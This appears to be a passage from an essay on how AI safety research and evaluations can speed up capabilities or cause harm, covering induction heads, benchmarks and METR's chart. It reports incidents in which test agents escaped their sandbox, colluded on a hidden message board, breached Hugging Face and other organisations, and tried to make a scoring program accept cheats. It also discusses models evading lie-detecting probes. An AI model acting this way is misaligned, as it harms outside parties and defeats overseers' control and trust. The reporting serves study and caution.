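- Researchers might change a network to make it easier to understand and find that it also works better. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case of this.
- A finding might give capabilities researchers an idea for a new design. They knew of two cases, both recent.
- Interpretability tools might speed up ordinary development. If a developer can look inside a model and see whether it has learned a concept, they can correct the training sooner.

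### Induction heads

The two cases are H3 and Hyena, language model designs that drew on the study of induction heads. An induction head is a small part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. For example, if a story introduces a vet called Marguerite Oyelaran and "Marguerite" appears again three pages later, the model can predict "Oyelaran" even if the name never appeared in its training data.

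*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, describes parts of a model called induction heads. The researchers argued that these parts account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict a text better the more of it the model has read. They measured this ability by comparing a model's prediction error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. They thought the subject mattered for safety, partly because in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate what a model will do after a long text.

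Transformers use a mechanism called attention, which compares each token in a text with the earlier ones. Doubling the length of the text requires about four times as many comparisons. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text, so the computation they need grows only slightly faster than its length. But they were worse than transformers at language.

### How the H3 design came about

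In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues wanted to know what state space models were missing. They tested small models on two tasks that the Anthropic researchers had linked to in-context learning. In the marker task, a model reads a string of symbols that includes a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to give the symbol that followed it the first time. In the pairs task, a model reads something like "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and has to answer 2.

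| Model | Marker task | Pairs task |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D, an older state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces, another older model | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models couldn't reliably recall what came after a particular symbol or compare symbols far apart. They designed H3 to do both. One part keeps the last few symbols, and another can hold a symbol for the rest of the text. When H3 reaches the 2 in the example, it checks whether the previous symbol was "a" and, if so, stores the 2. When "a" comes up again, it outputs the 2.

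They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). H3 scored 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 for the better of the two older designs. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers scored 19.6. But the same kind of hybrid built with Gated State Spaces scored 19.8, although Gated State Spaces had done badly on both small tasks. Most of the H3 hybrid's lead over the transformer therefore seems to come from mixing two kinds of layer, an idea that owes little to the study of induction heads.

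The largest H3 hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters. It predicted text somewhat better than a transformer of the same size, but GPT-3 was already about 65 times as large.

### Hyena

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalised H3 and used no attention. They also made the small tasks harder, with longer sequences and more symbols, because an easy version can hide a model's weaknesses. On a sequence of 131,000 symbols, Hyena solved the pairs task 97.2% of the time, while H3 solved it 0.6% of the time.

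At 355 million parameters, Hyena predicted text about as well as a transformer after training on 15 billion tokens (perplexity 9.2 versus 9.1). It needed about 18% fewer calculations, which Poli and colleagues round to 20%. Hyena avoids the calculations that attention uses to compare tokens. These make up a smaller share of the total in a wider model, so the saving would shrink in larger models unless the texts also became longer. But at 64,000 tokens, the Hyena layer ran about 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention.

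Poli and colleagues also found that the designs that did best on the small tasks tended to do best on real text. This finding may matter more than Hyena itself, because if small tasks predict which designs will work, developers can reject bad ideas before starting a long training run. That would help capabilities by speeding up ordinary development, the third way on Hobbhahn and Chan's list.

### What the case proves

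H3 and Hyena show that interpretability research can contribute to capabilities, since their designers credit it. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), the announcement of Hyena by Stanford's Hazy Research group, states that the design would not have been possible without "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". It gives the same credit to earlier long-sequence models and to new ways of constructing long filters.

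Fu and colleagues used interpretability to diagnose a weakness in state space models, but they took the form of the H3 layer from state space models and from linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute. They cite a 2016 paper for the pairs task, so that test existed a year before the transformer. Without the work on induction heads, the same group or another might have found the weakness a little later with that test. Nobody knows how much later, so the case doesn't show how much time the interpretability work saved.

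The case also doesn't show that interpretability helps capabilities more than safety. But the Anthropic researchers were concerned about how models behave after reading long texts, and their work helped others design models that can read longer ones.

The line of research continued after Hyena. *Mamba* (2023) describes a state space model that selects what to keep in its summary based on its input. The model combines an earlier design with a standard part of the transformer, and the paper reports improvements on real data up to a million tokens long. Because designs can influence their successors, the effects of H3 and Hyena can't be judged only by whether anyone still uses them.

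### What Hobbhahn and Chan concluded

Apart from these two cases, Hobbhahn and Chan thought that work on understanding particular networks had caused very few capability gains. But they warned that this might only mean the field was too immature to be useful for anything, since they thought interpretability probably helps capabilities in proportion to how much it helps alignment.

Hobbhahn and Chan also expected a few findings to have most of the effect. One example could be a breakthrough on superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so that a single neuron helps represent several. Many networks seem to do this, and it makes them hard to interpret. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that such a breakthrough could greatly improve interpretability but could also lead to designs that need only a tenth of the computation. Someone who has published five minor findings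 without harm therefore can't conclude that a major one will be safe.

They worry most about interpretability research that yields basic insights into how networks work, since these can change how developers design or train networks. They worry less about probing, in which researchers train a small program to detect something in a network's internal activity, such as whether the network represents a statement as true. In their view, finding another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk. They recommend sharing the riskiest work with a few trusted people first.

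### Five researchers' views

Hobbhahn and Chan also asked other researchers, including Richard Ngo, who thought it was clearly good to publalmost all mechanistic interpretability work. He considered the danger such a low priority that he assumed objectors were mainly following a moral rule against contributing to capabilities, not estimating the effects.

Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. But he thought it was too hard and paralysing to trace remote effects, such as the chance that someone will one day build on a basic insight. He cared more about which projects people choose and what the field admires. He wanted the field to value understanding, and said he would be sad if making models better became the way to gain status.

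Stephen Casper pointed out that making a network more interpretable often makes it less capable. His examples included compressing networks and dividing them into separate modules. He also listed adversarial training, but that doesn't always reduce performance. His argument is a good one about methods that change a network to make it easier to understand. It doesn't apply to H3, because the researchers who studied induction heads were only trying to explain transformers, and other people used their findings to design H3.

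Lucius Bushnaq thought interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was still very bad. He thought aligning a model and detecting deception would probably require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that is roughly as good as GPT-2. Anyone who understood them that well could probably also improve them enormously, he argued, because people had found current designs mostly by guesswork and he doubted these were anywhere near the best possible.

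Nate Soares supports interpretability research and wants the field to grow. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expects that if it succeeds enough to matter, it will "start stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us". He thinks researchers will need to work in private by then. He also stresses that people who want more secrecy should worry first about openly published capabilities research.

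These views conflict less than they seem to. Ngo and Nanda were mainly judging the research people were doing in 2023, which Soares and Bushnaq also considered fairly harmless. The disagreement is about what happens if the field succeeds.

### Whether success changes the balance

If interpretability helps safety and capabilities in a fixed proportion, how much it succeeds doesn't change whether the research is good on balance. Suppose we could score people's understanding of neural networks from 0 to 100, and each point brought three units of benefit through safety and one unit of harm through capabilities. Raising the score from 5 to 95 would increase the harm, but it would also raise the net benefit from 10 units to 190.

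Soares's warning depends on capability gains coming before safety gains. Suppose instead that capability gains begin at a score of 40, while the safety gains that matter, such as reliably detecting deception, begin only at 80. A field that got stuck at 60 would have done harm, and one that reached 80 would still have to make up for the harm it did on the way. So the main question is whether partial understanding helps much with safety. If a probe that catches half of a model's lies is already useful, safety gains begin early and the warning is weaker. The warning is stronger if Bushnaq is right that safety needs an almost complete understanding.

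People also draw opposite conclusions from the fact that far more researchers work on capabilities than on safety. One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a forum post about H3, argued that capabilities researchers will therefore make more use of any finding that helps both. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that because so few people work on interpretability, publishing speeds up the field a lot relative to capabilities research.

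A calculation with invented numbers shows how both can be right. Suppose there are 100 safety researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers. A finding makes half of the safety researchers and 1% of the capabilities researchers 10% more productive for a year:

| | Researchers helped | Extra work | Share of the field's yearly work | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 50 | 5 person-years | 5% | 18 days |
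| Capabilities | 200 | 20 person-years | 0.1% | 9 hours |

The finding adds four times as much work to capabilities as to safety, but it moves safety research forward by about 18 days and capabilities by less than half a day. The days matter more, because the aim is for safety to be ready in time. But if the finding were a new network design that made all 20,000 capabilities researchers 10% more productive, capabilities research would gain over 36 days in a year. The number of people in each field matters less than how widely capabilities researchers can use the finding.

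### What had changed by 2025

By 2025, some researchers saw a stronger case that interpretability improves models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replied to colleagues who considered the field useless. He wrote that the discovery of induction heads had led to better state space models, including H3 and the later BASED. He credited other interpretability work with making language models easier to steer from the inside and improving transformers that process images, and long study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements" in models.

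The claim about attention is plausible, but it depends on what counts as interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis guided by intuition and experiment, which most engineers do when a model misbehaves. One of his examples is the way transformers keep track of word order. Researchers studied the limits of the older method and found better ones, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. This is good evidence that understanding leads to improvement, but weaker evidence that a safety team would strengthen models by mapping mechanisms in a small one, since capabilities researchers would have studied word order anyway. Potts was also defending his field to people who want better models, so he had a reason to emphasise such successes.

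Potts is much gloomier about safety. He is optimistic about the long run, but he thinks interpretability hasn't come close to making AI safer so far. In 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively. According to Potts, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's internal mechanisms to find the cause or the remedy.

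If Potts is right on both points, interpretability research had produced several capability gains by 2025 without a clear success in safety. That fits Soares's fear about timing better than the idea that safety and capability benefits grow in proportion. But the gains Potts lists are mostly modest, and a research method can be useful to safety researchers before it solves a well-known problem.

Potts advises the field to make more concrete improvements to models and to "diversify away from AI safety", which is close to the culture Nanda hoped to avoid. If the field follows this advice, more of its contribution to capabilities will be deliberate, and any estimate of that contribution that assumes interpretability researchers aren't trying to improve capabilities will be too low.

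### Using interpretability in training

Researchers can also use what they find inside a model to train it. Zou and colleagues did this in the experiment that made a model more honest and more accurate. Nanda expected that combining interpretability with RLHF would improve capabilities and alignment. He still thought researchers should try it, partly to find out whether such training stops the interpretability tools from working.

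Using an interpretability tool in training could make the tool unreliable, because training favours any change that lowers the penalty. Suppose a probe detects 90 of every 100 lies a model tells, and a developer penalises the model whenever the probe detects one. The model might lie less, but it might go on lying in the ways the probe missed, or its internal activity might change so that the probe no longer detects its lies. In all three cases the probe detects fewer lies, so the developer can't use it to tell whether the training worked.

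Hobbhahn and Chan compare this to leaking the answers to a test. If developers train models against every published tool for detecting deception, the models may pass those tests and still deceive people in ways nobody thought of. They advise keeping some tests in reserve. In the example, the developer could train with one probe and check the result with another not used in training. But a model that learned to evade the first might also evade the second.

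A commenter on Soares's post was more hopeful, expecting interpretability tools in everyday use to improve as other software does, through thousands of people using them, complaining and fixing small faults. The commenter would rather have capabilities six months further ahead, with most developers looking inside their models, than have neither the tools nor the extra progress. Six months is a large acceleration, well above even the critic's estimate of 8–16 weeks for ChatGPT. It would be worthwhile only if developers used the tools to find dangerous behaviour as well as to improve performance.

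### How the 2023 predictions have fared

The September 2023 forum post about H3 predicted that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring powerful AI much closer. The prediction seems to have held, since neither design has replaced the transformer and there is no sign that either caused a large jump in capabilities.

According to the post, this type of architecture was also unlikely to become the state of the art. This prediction is harder to check, because *Mamba* and other designs developed the approach further and leading companies reveal little about how they build their best models. A company could also use a hybrid, as Fu and colleagues did, and still call it a transformer.

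A researcher who co-wrote the 2023 review replied to the post that, as far as he knew, no capability gain credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew. Potts's example of word order counts against this claim under his broad definition of interpretability, but the claim still looks reasonable if interpretability covers only work that traces the mechanisms inside a network.

Soares and Bushnaq predicted that large capability gains will come if researchers reach a deep understanding of neural networks. Nobody has yet understood them well enough to write a language model as good as GPT-2 by hand, so the lack of large gains so far doesn't count against the prediction. But the lack of gains does mean that a team planning an ordinary interpretability project can expect little spillover into capabilities, unless it has a specific reason to think its findings would help someone design or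 train a better network.

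## Evaluations and benchmarks: targets for developers and accidents during tests

An interpretability finding speeds up AI development only if someone works out how to build a better network from it. A developer can use an evaluation more directly, because it already contains tasks, a way of marking the answers and a score to beat. A benchmark of hazardous knowledge can also inform attackers, but even a test of harmless skills such as mathematics or programming can do damage:

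- Developers may train their models on the tasks, or on others like them.
- Testers look for ways to draw the best performance out of a model, and developers can copy these.
- The results can attract investment and encourage companies to race each other.
- A model under test may harm someone outside the test.

### How a test becomes training material

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. A test for an agent usually consists of a task, a simulated workplace and a program that grades the result. Training an agent with reinforcement learning requires the same three things. If a safety team builds 200 tasks to test whether a model can repair a broken website without help, a developer who obtains them can have a model attempt each task thousands of times and reinforce the behavior that earned high grades.

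Suppose this training raises the model's score on the 200 tasks from 40% to 70%, and its score on 200 new tasks of the same kind from 40% to 52%. Then 12 points of the rise reflect skill the model can use on other tasks, which is a capability spillover. The other 18 points come from learning those particular tasks. They don't make the model more capable, but they lead anyone who trusts the benchmark to overestimate the model.

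Developers already buy material of this kind. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that developers pay start-ups to build copies of popular apps, such as Salesforce and Excel, for models to practise in. One supplier, the two-year-old Fleet, reached a valuation of $750 million. With so much on sale, one safety team's 200 tasks would usually add little, unless they covered a skill nobody else had worked out how to grade.

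### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Existing models had solved about 2% of them. The next month, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* clarified the terms in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that was still unfinished, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and didn't get it until shortly before the o3 announcement.

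According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the institute should have pushed harder to be open about its arrangement with OpenAI. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the benchmark material. OpenAI denied using it to guide o3's development, and no public evidence contradicts this.

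A developer that promises not to train on a benchmark can still use it in other ways, such as choosing which version of a model to keep. Suppose the developer has 20 versions, each able to solve 25% of such problems, and keeps the one that scores best on 250 of them. Chance typically shifts a score on 250 problems by about 2.7 percentage points, so the best of the 20 would probably score about 30%. The inflation would be smaller in practice, because versions of the same model tend to fail on the same problems.

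A private set of problems can expose a model that has memorised the answers. It is less reliable for detecting the subtler inflation in this example, because luck typically moves a score on only 50 problems by about six points. A larger private set would help, as would an agreement that the funder sees no solutions.

FrontierMath is therefore a clear example of a conflict of interest but a weak example of spillover, because nobody has shown that the problems OpenAI paid for made its models better at mathematics. OpenAI presumably expected some benefit from them, but that may have been publicity or a better measure of its own progress.

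### Mechanize

In April 2025, Besiroglu and two colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, left Epoch AI to found Mechanize. They wanted to automate the whole economy as soon as possible by building simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data. Mechanize says it sells reinforcement learning environments to the leading AI labs. A model might have to debug an application, for example, and its grade on the task serves as its reward in training.

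Google wanted Mechanize's team to help it catch up in AI coding. In August, Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that a deal would be worth more than $1.5 billion, or about $43 million per employee. Google had completed the deal to bring in the start-up's staff by September, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (Sina, 2026). Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August.

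Critics on an online forum complained that money from people worried about AI had helped train the founders of a company that speeds up AI development. Epoch AI had received grants from Open Philanthropy and asked for donations on the same forum. Others replied that Epoch AI had never been a safety organisation, and that the founders had long said openly that they doubted AI was very dangerous.

By the definition used here, faster automation was a downside effect of the earlier grants, at least for any funder who hoped to make AI development more cautious. It was not a downside effect of founding Mechanize, because the founders intended it. The size of the effect is hard to say, because other companies were selling similar environments, the three founders could have joined an AI company directly, and there is no public evidence that they used Epoch AI's benchmarks in their products. Still,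 people who can write a good test of an agent can also write good training material, so a funder should ask applicants what they think about faster AI progress before paying them to develop that skill.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A model may do badly on a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Testers therefore try to get the best performance the model is capable of, which is called elicitation. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests advanced models, has published guidance on how to do this.

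METR (2024) gives several reasons for the effort. Someone who steals a model could train it further, and the users of a popular model will try many approaches that its testers never thought of. A developer could also have adjusted a model to fail the specific tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Hiding an ability this way is harder when testers actively look for it.

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks with plain instructions, and 55% when the testers give it a place to keep notes and a program that checks its work and returns the mistakes. If the testers report only the 20%, people will underestimate the model. If they publish the tools, every developer can use them to reach 55%. Publishing the higher score with only a general description of the tools can reduce that risk, but it makes the result harder for other researchers to check.

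According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved learn about the unreleased models that METR tests. METR shares its methods, tasks and software more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of this work. It also offers Hawk, an open-source platform for running large-scale tests of agents. Outside researchers can use Hawk to check a company's claims, and a company can use it to see which of its own agents works best.

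Publishing elicitation methods probably does little to advance capabilities in most cases, because developers have strong commercial reasons to find the same tricks. For instance, within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that it reasoned better if it wrote out its steps. But if testers achieve a jump from 20% to 55% that nobody else seems to have achieved, they should estimate its effect on capabilities as they would for a new training method.

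### METR's time-horizon chart

METR is best known for a chart showing the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its researchers paid software experts to do programming and AI research tasks, and timed them. They then gave AI agents the same tasks and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. If a model completes nearly all the tasks that take a person ten minutes, half of those that take two hours and hardly any that take a day, its 50% time horizon is two hours. The model itself may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task.

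The chart showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. By April 2026, it had recently been doubling every three to four months, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), first published in the New York Times. The article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's scores and that investors study the chart closely. It describes the claim that the chart is holding up the global stock market as only a slight exaggeration.

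The venture capital firm Sequoia used METR's trend in an essay for founders, *2026*, which calls the performance of long-horizon agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". Sequoia assumed that agents could reliably work for about 30 minutes in January 2026. If that time doubles every seven months, it reaches eight hours in the spring of 2028, so Sequoia predicted that agents would do a full day's work by that year. It extended the same trend to a century of work by 2037.

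The data aren't good enough to be relied on that heavily. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, so each task accounts for about seven percentage points of the success rate in that range. METR had also made the tasks' topics public, so a company could raise its models' horizons by training on them, perhaps without meaning to.

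METR has tried to limit the rivalry. One of its researchers, speaking personally, said that it publishes no leaderboard, keeps many tasks private and chose not to colour its time-horizon chart by company. Its early publications, from when it was a project called ARC Evals, had a similar safeguard. A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* worried that companies would compete for the best result and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task, without naming the model. A team member replied that ARC Evals had published only the number of agents that completed each task, which also made models harder to compare. The time-horizon chart does name the models, so companies can still compare their scores.

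### Whether the chart caused the progress

A benchmark's scores can rise even if the benchmark didn't cause the progress it measures. METR published its chart in March 2025, so it can't have influenced the models released before then, which already followed the trend. *METR Time Horizons* notes that Epoch AI's broader index of capabilities also began rising faster in early 2024, a year before the chart existed. METR later studied nine other benchmarks, in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving, and found broadly similar rates of improvement.

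This is good evidence that the chart didn't start the trend, but weaker evidence about what happened afterwards. A commenter who made the point about dates added that AI improves with scale according to laws that don't depend on anyone's will. Someone still has to decide to pay for the scale, and a chart can influence that decision.

Researchers can check whether developers are aiming at a benchmark by comparing models' scores on it with their scores on similar tasks that nobody outside the test team has seen. The figures below are invented.

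| | Gain in the year before publication | Gain in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark | 10 points | 20 points | +10 |
| Similar private tasks | 10 points | 14 points | +4 |

Progress sped up on both sets, but by six points more on the published one. That difference suggests that developers worked towards the benchmark or very similar tasks. The four-point speedup common to both sets could have many causes.

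However, this comparison would miss any effect the chart had on investment. If the chart persuaded investors to pay for larger models, those models would do better on private tasks too. The similar progress on nine other benchmarks is therefore evidence against companies having trained narrowly for METR's tasks, but not against the chart having attracted investment. Evidence that it did would have to come from dated decisions, such as a fund approving an investment because of the chart or a company increasing a budget to reach a certain horizon.

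The METR researcher made a similar point. If the chart's main effect were to speed up AI, he would expect companies to ask METR how to improve their agents, business customers to choose models by their time horizons, and company plans to include targets for time horizons. He didn't think this was happening. Someone who works at an AI company agreed that METR's benchmark had nothing to do with the company's interest in long tasks. Both people have reasons to play down the effect. Sequoia, an investor, did use the chart in its essay to argue for a bet, but it was already enthusiastic about AI and might have made the same bets without the chart.

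### The case for publishing

ARC Evals asked Paul Christiano, who had helped set it up, to explain why he wanted it to share more, and he did so in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argues that developers who underestimate their systems won't invest enough in precautions. For example, they might guard a model poorly because they don't realise how much harm a thief could do with it, or wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use. He also thinks governments respond mainly to what AI systems can do. He guesses that a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

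Christiano accepts that publishing information about what models can do can speed up progress, mostly by attracting investment. But he thinks the people pushing hardest for faster progress already have this information, so publication mainly informs everyone else. His "wild guess" is that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm.

He also thinks part of the lost time comes back. If developers make the easy improvements to agents now, they can't make them later, when more money arrives. He guesses that each day of acceleration from better agents gives back half a day later on, and that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now. The loss and the gain then cancel out:

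−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

Both numbers are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. This table gives the net effect of losing one day now, in days of today's value.

| Days given back later | If a later day is worth the same | If it is worth twice as much | If it is worth four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |

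The last row is possible because work that speeds up AI now may also speed it up later. Christiano points out that the number of days given back must average zero across all kinds of progress. He expects it to be positive in areas that have had little investment and negative in areas that have had a lot. Agents were a neglected area in 2023 but no longer are, as the price reported for Mechanize suggests. By his reasoning, a result that speeds up work on agents probably does more harm now than it would have then.

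Accurate measurement of capabilities also matters because, as Open Philanthropy points out, many plans for governing AI depend on it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments, and a group of government institutes agreed to share information about evaluations. A company might promise, for example, to protect a model against theft once it can do a skilled programmer's full day of work. If a poor test shows that the model can do only three hours of work when it can really do ten, the company will release it without the protection and believe it has kept its promise.

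Governments could receive the results privately, which would give investors less to act on. But voters, journalists and outside researchers then couldn't tell whether a government had ignored a warning, and a company could more easily dispute a result that nobody else had seen.

### The case against another capability chart

*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a forum post by someone who wrote one of METR's tasks, argues that the time-horizon chart probably increases the danger. The author thinks the chart is more useful to AI companies and their investors than to the public, because anyone who uses AI every day already has a fair idea of what it can do. The author accepts that governments have learned from it, though perhaps without drawing the right conclusions.

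The post compares the chart with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said in 2000 that the law had become a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies invested to keep up with the curve for fear of falling behind. In a separate discussion, the METR researcher noted that chip makers could plan the next step in advance, which is much harder with a time horizon. That is a fair point about engineering plans, but investors can bet on a trend without knowing how anyone will continue it.

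The author prefers tests that imply how AI should develop. For example, METR also measures how easily people can monitor what a model is doing. Competition between companies on that score would be useful, provided the score didn't just rise with general capabilities, as many safety scores do. Tests of clearly harmful skills are also less likely to start a race, because few companies would want to advertise that their model is the best at helping terrorists.

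Christiano's argument was stronger when few people outside the industry knew what language models could do. In 2026, governments would learn less from a new chart of general ability, and it would still give developers something to compete over. A team would need to name a decision that the chart could improve, such as when a company must add a safeguard. A team that tests for a specific danger can usually name such a decision more easily.

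### The break-in at Hugging Face

A test can also do harm while it is running, and publishing less does not prevent that. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also reached other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

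Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement. It didn't know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a very capable research model that it had not released. The company ran the models with reduced safeguards. Testers have a reason to do this, since they can't tell whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to try. But the test environment then has to prevent harm that the safeguards would normally prevent.

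The planners assumed that the environment was secure and that the agents in it were separate from one another, though they had reasons to doubt both assumptions. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and had caused an outage in a shared internal system in early July. Axios reported that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

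OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, work on its premises for a total of six days. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, explains in a summary under the same title that about 1,200 agents OpenAI meant to keep separate had used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. METR found that about 700 joined the attack.

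The investigation also changed the explanation for the agents' behavior. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers to the benchmark in Hugging Face's datasets. The investigators found that the agents had developed a cheat for the whole benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept cheats. METR believes the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked. If so, storing the answers more securely might not have prevented the attack.

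The risk that an agent gets out during such a test grows with the number of agents. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out, the chance that at least one does is about 11%. The danger is greater if the agents can communicate, because one agent's discovery can help the others. Safety reviewers who consider only a single agent would miss both effects.

Afterwards, OpenAI took a two-week break from the reinforcement learning it used to prepare its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents in more depth. They would establish whether the agents had deceived people, whether they might have done something worse in other conditions, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, according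 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

### The Anthropic and AISI tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The evaluations were misconfigured, so the planners were wrong about what the models could reach.

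In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A halt prevents further accidents of this kind, but if the company keeps developing models, people will know less about what the newer ones can do. A halt makes most sense if the company also delays any release that depends on the missing tests.

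The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), 19 actions in all. A team could easily miss a problem this common in a small trial. If each run has an 8% chance of a problem, the team has about a 43% chance of seeing none in ten runs and about an 8% chance of seeing none in thirty.

A trial run without incidents is weak evidence that the full test will be safe, especially if the full test will use more agents or a more capable model. Planners are better protected if they assume that the model has the ability they are testing for. In a test of whether a model can break into computer networks, they would work out what the model could reach if it succeeded, have someone outside the project check the answer, and agree beforehand who will stop the test at the first unexpected action.

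## When a safety method works and still does harm

A safety method that works as intended may still do harm, even without a leak, a spillover or an accident. Bad operators can use it too. It may also lead developers to release systems they would otherwise have held back, or lead people to drop other precautions.

### Obedience to the wrong people

In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), future systems that do virtually all intellectual work much better than people. An AGI with goals nobody intended might take control from humanity, but one that reliably does what its operators want would give them enough power to take control themselves.

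They think there are ways out in principle. A system aligned with everyone's interests would leave nobody outside the group it serves. Developers might also align a system well enough to prevent a takeover, but not well enough for anyone to rely on it through a long plan. In practice, though, several methods help whoever controls a model to bend it to their own wishes:

- RLHF makes a model more helpful, including to people with bad aims. So does constitutional AI, a variant in which a model gives the feedback instead of a person. Its inventors conceded in 2022 that it makes harmful systems easier to train.
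- Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues used to make a model more honest, can also make a model less honest.
- Corrigibility is a system's openness to correction from outside. Someone who seizes the controls can "correct" the system towards their own ends.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways round the refusals, and a little further training can remove them.

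Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that it would be very hard to cause a catastrophe by misusing a system nobody had aligned, because its behaviour would be too unpredictable. That seems right, but it compares today's methods with no method at all, and a team planning a project needs to know what the next improvement would add. For long plans, it may add a lot. If a model follows each instruction 97% of the time and its lapses are independent, it completes a 100-step plan without a lapse about 5% of the time. At 99%, it does so about 37% of the time, and the gain is the same for a criminal gang's plan as for a hospital's.

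### A censor's tools

The argument about AGI is speculative, but some governments and companies already use alignment methods for political control. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) collect examples of this from each stage of building a model. They count a use as misuse if it violates human rights such as free expression, or if it benefits a few powerful people and harms users.

| Stage | What a censor can do | Reported example | Computing power needed |
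|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the pretraining text | Keep a subject out of the model's knowledge | Chinese developers filter text with lists of banned keywords | Very high |
| Post-training | Teach the model to refuse a subject or take a side | China's internet regulator requires sets of questions that models must refuse | Moderate to high |
| Running the model | Add hidden instructions or filter the answers | The Chinese model Yi-large replaced an answer critical of President Xi with a refusal | Negligible to moderate |

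The refusal sets reportedly contain 5,000 to 10,000 prompts, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Censorship can also spread unintentionally. Some Western models give censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese because the Chinese government has shaped much of the text available for training.

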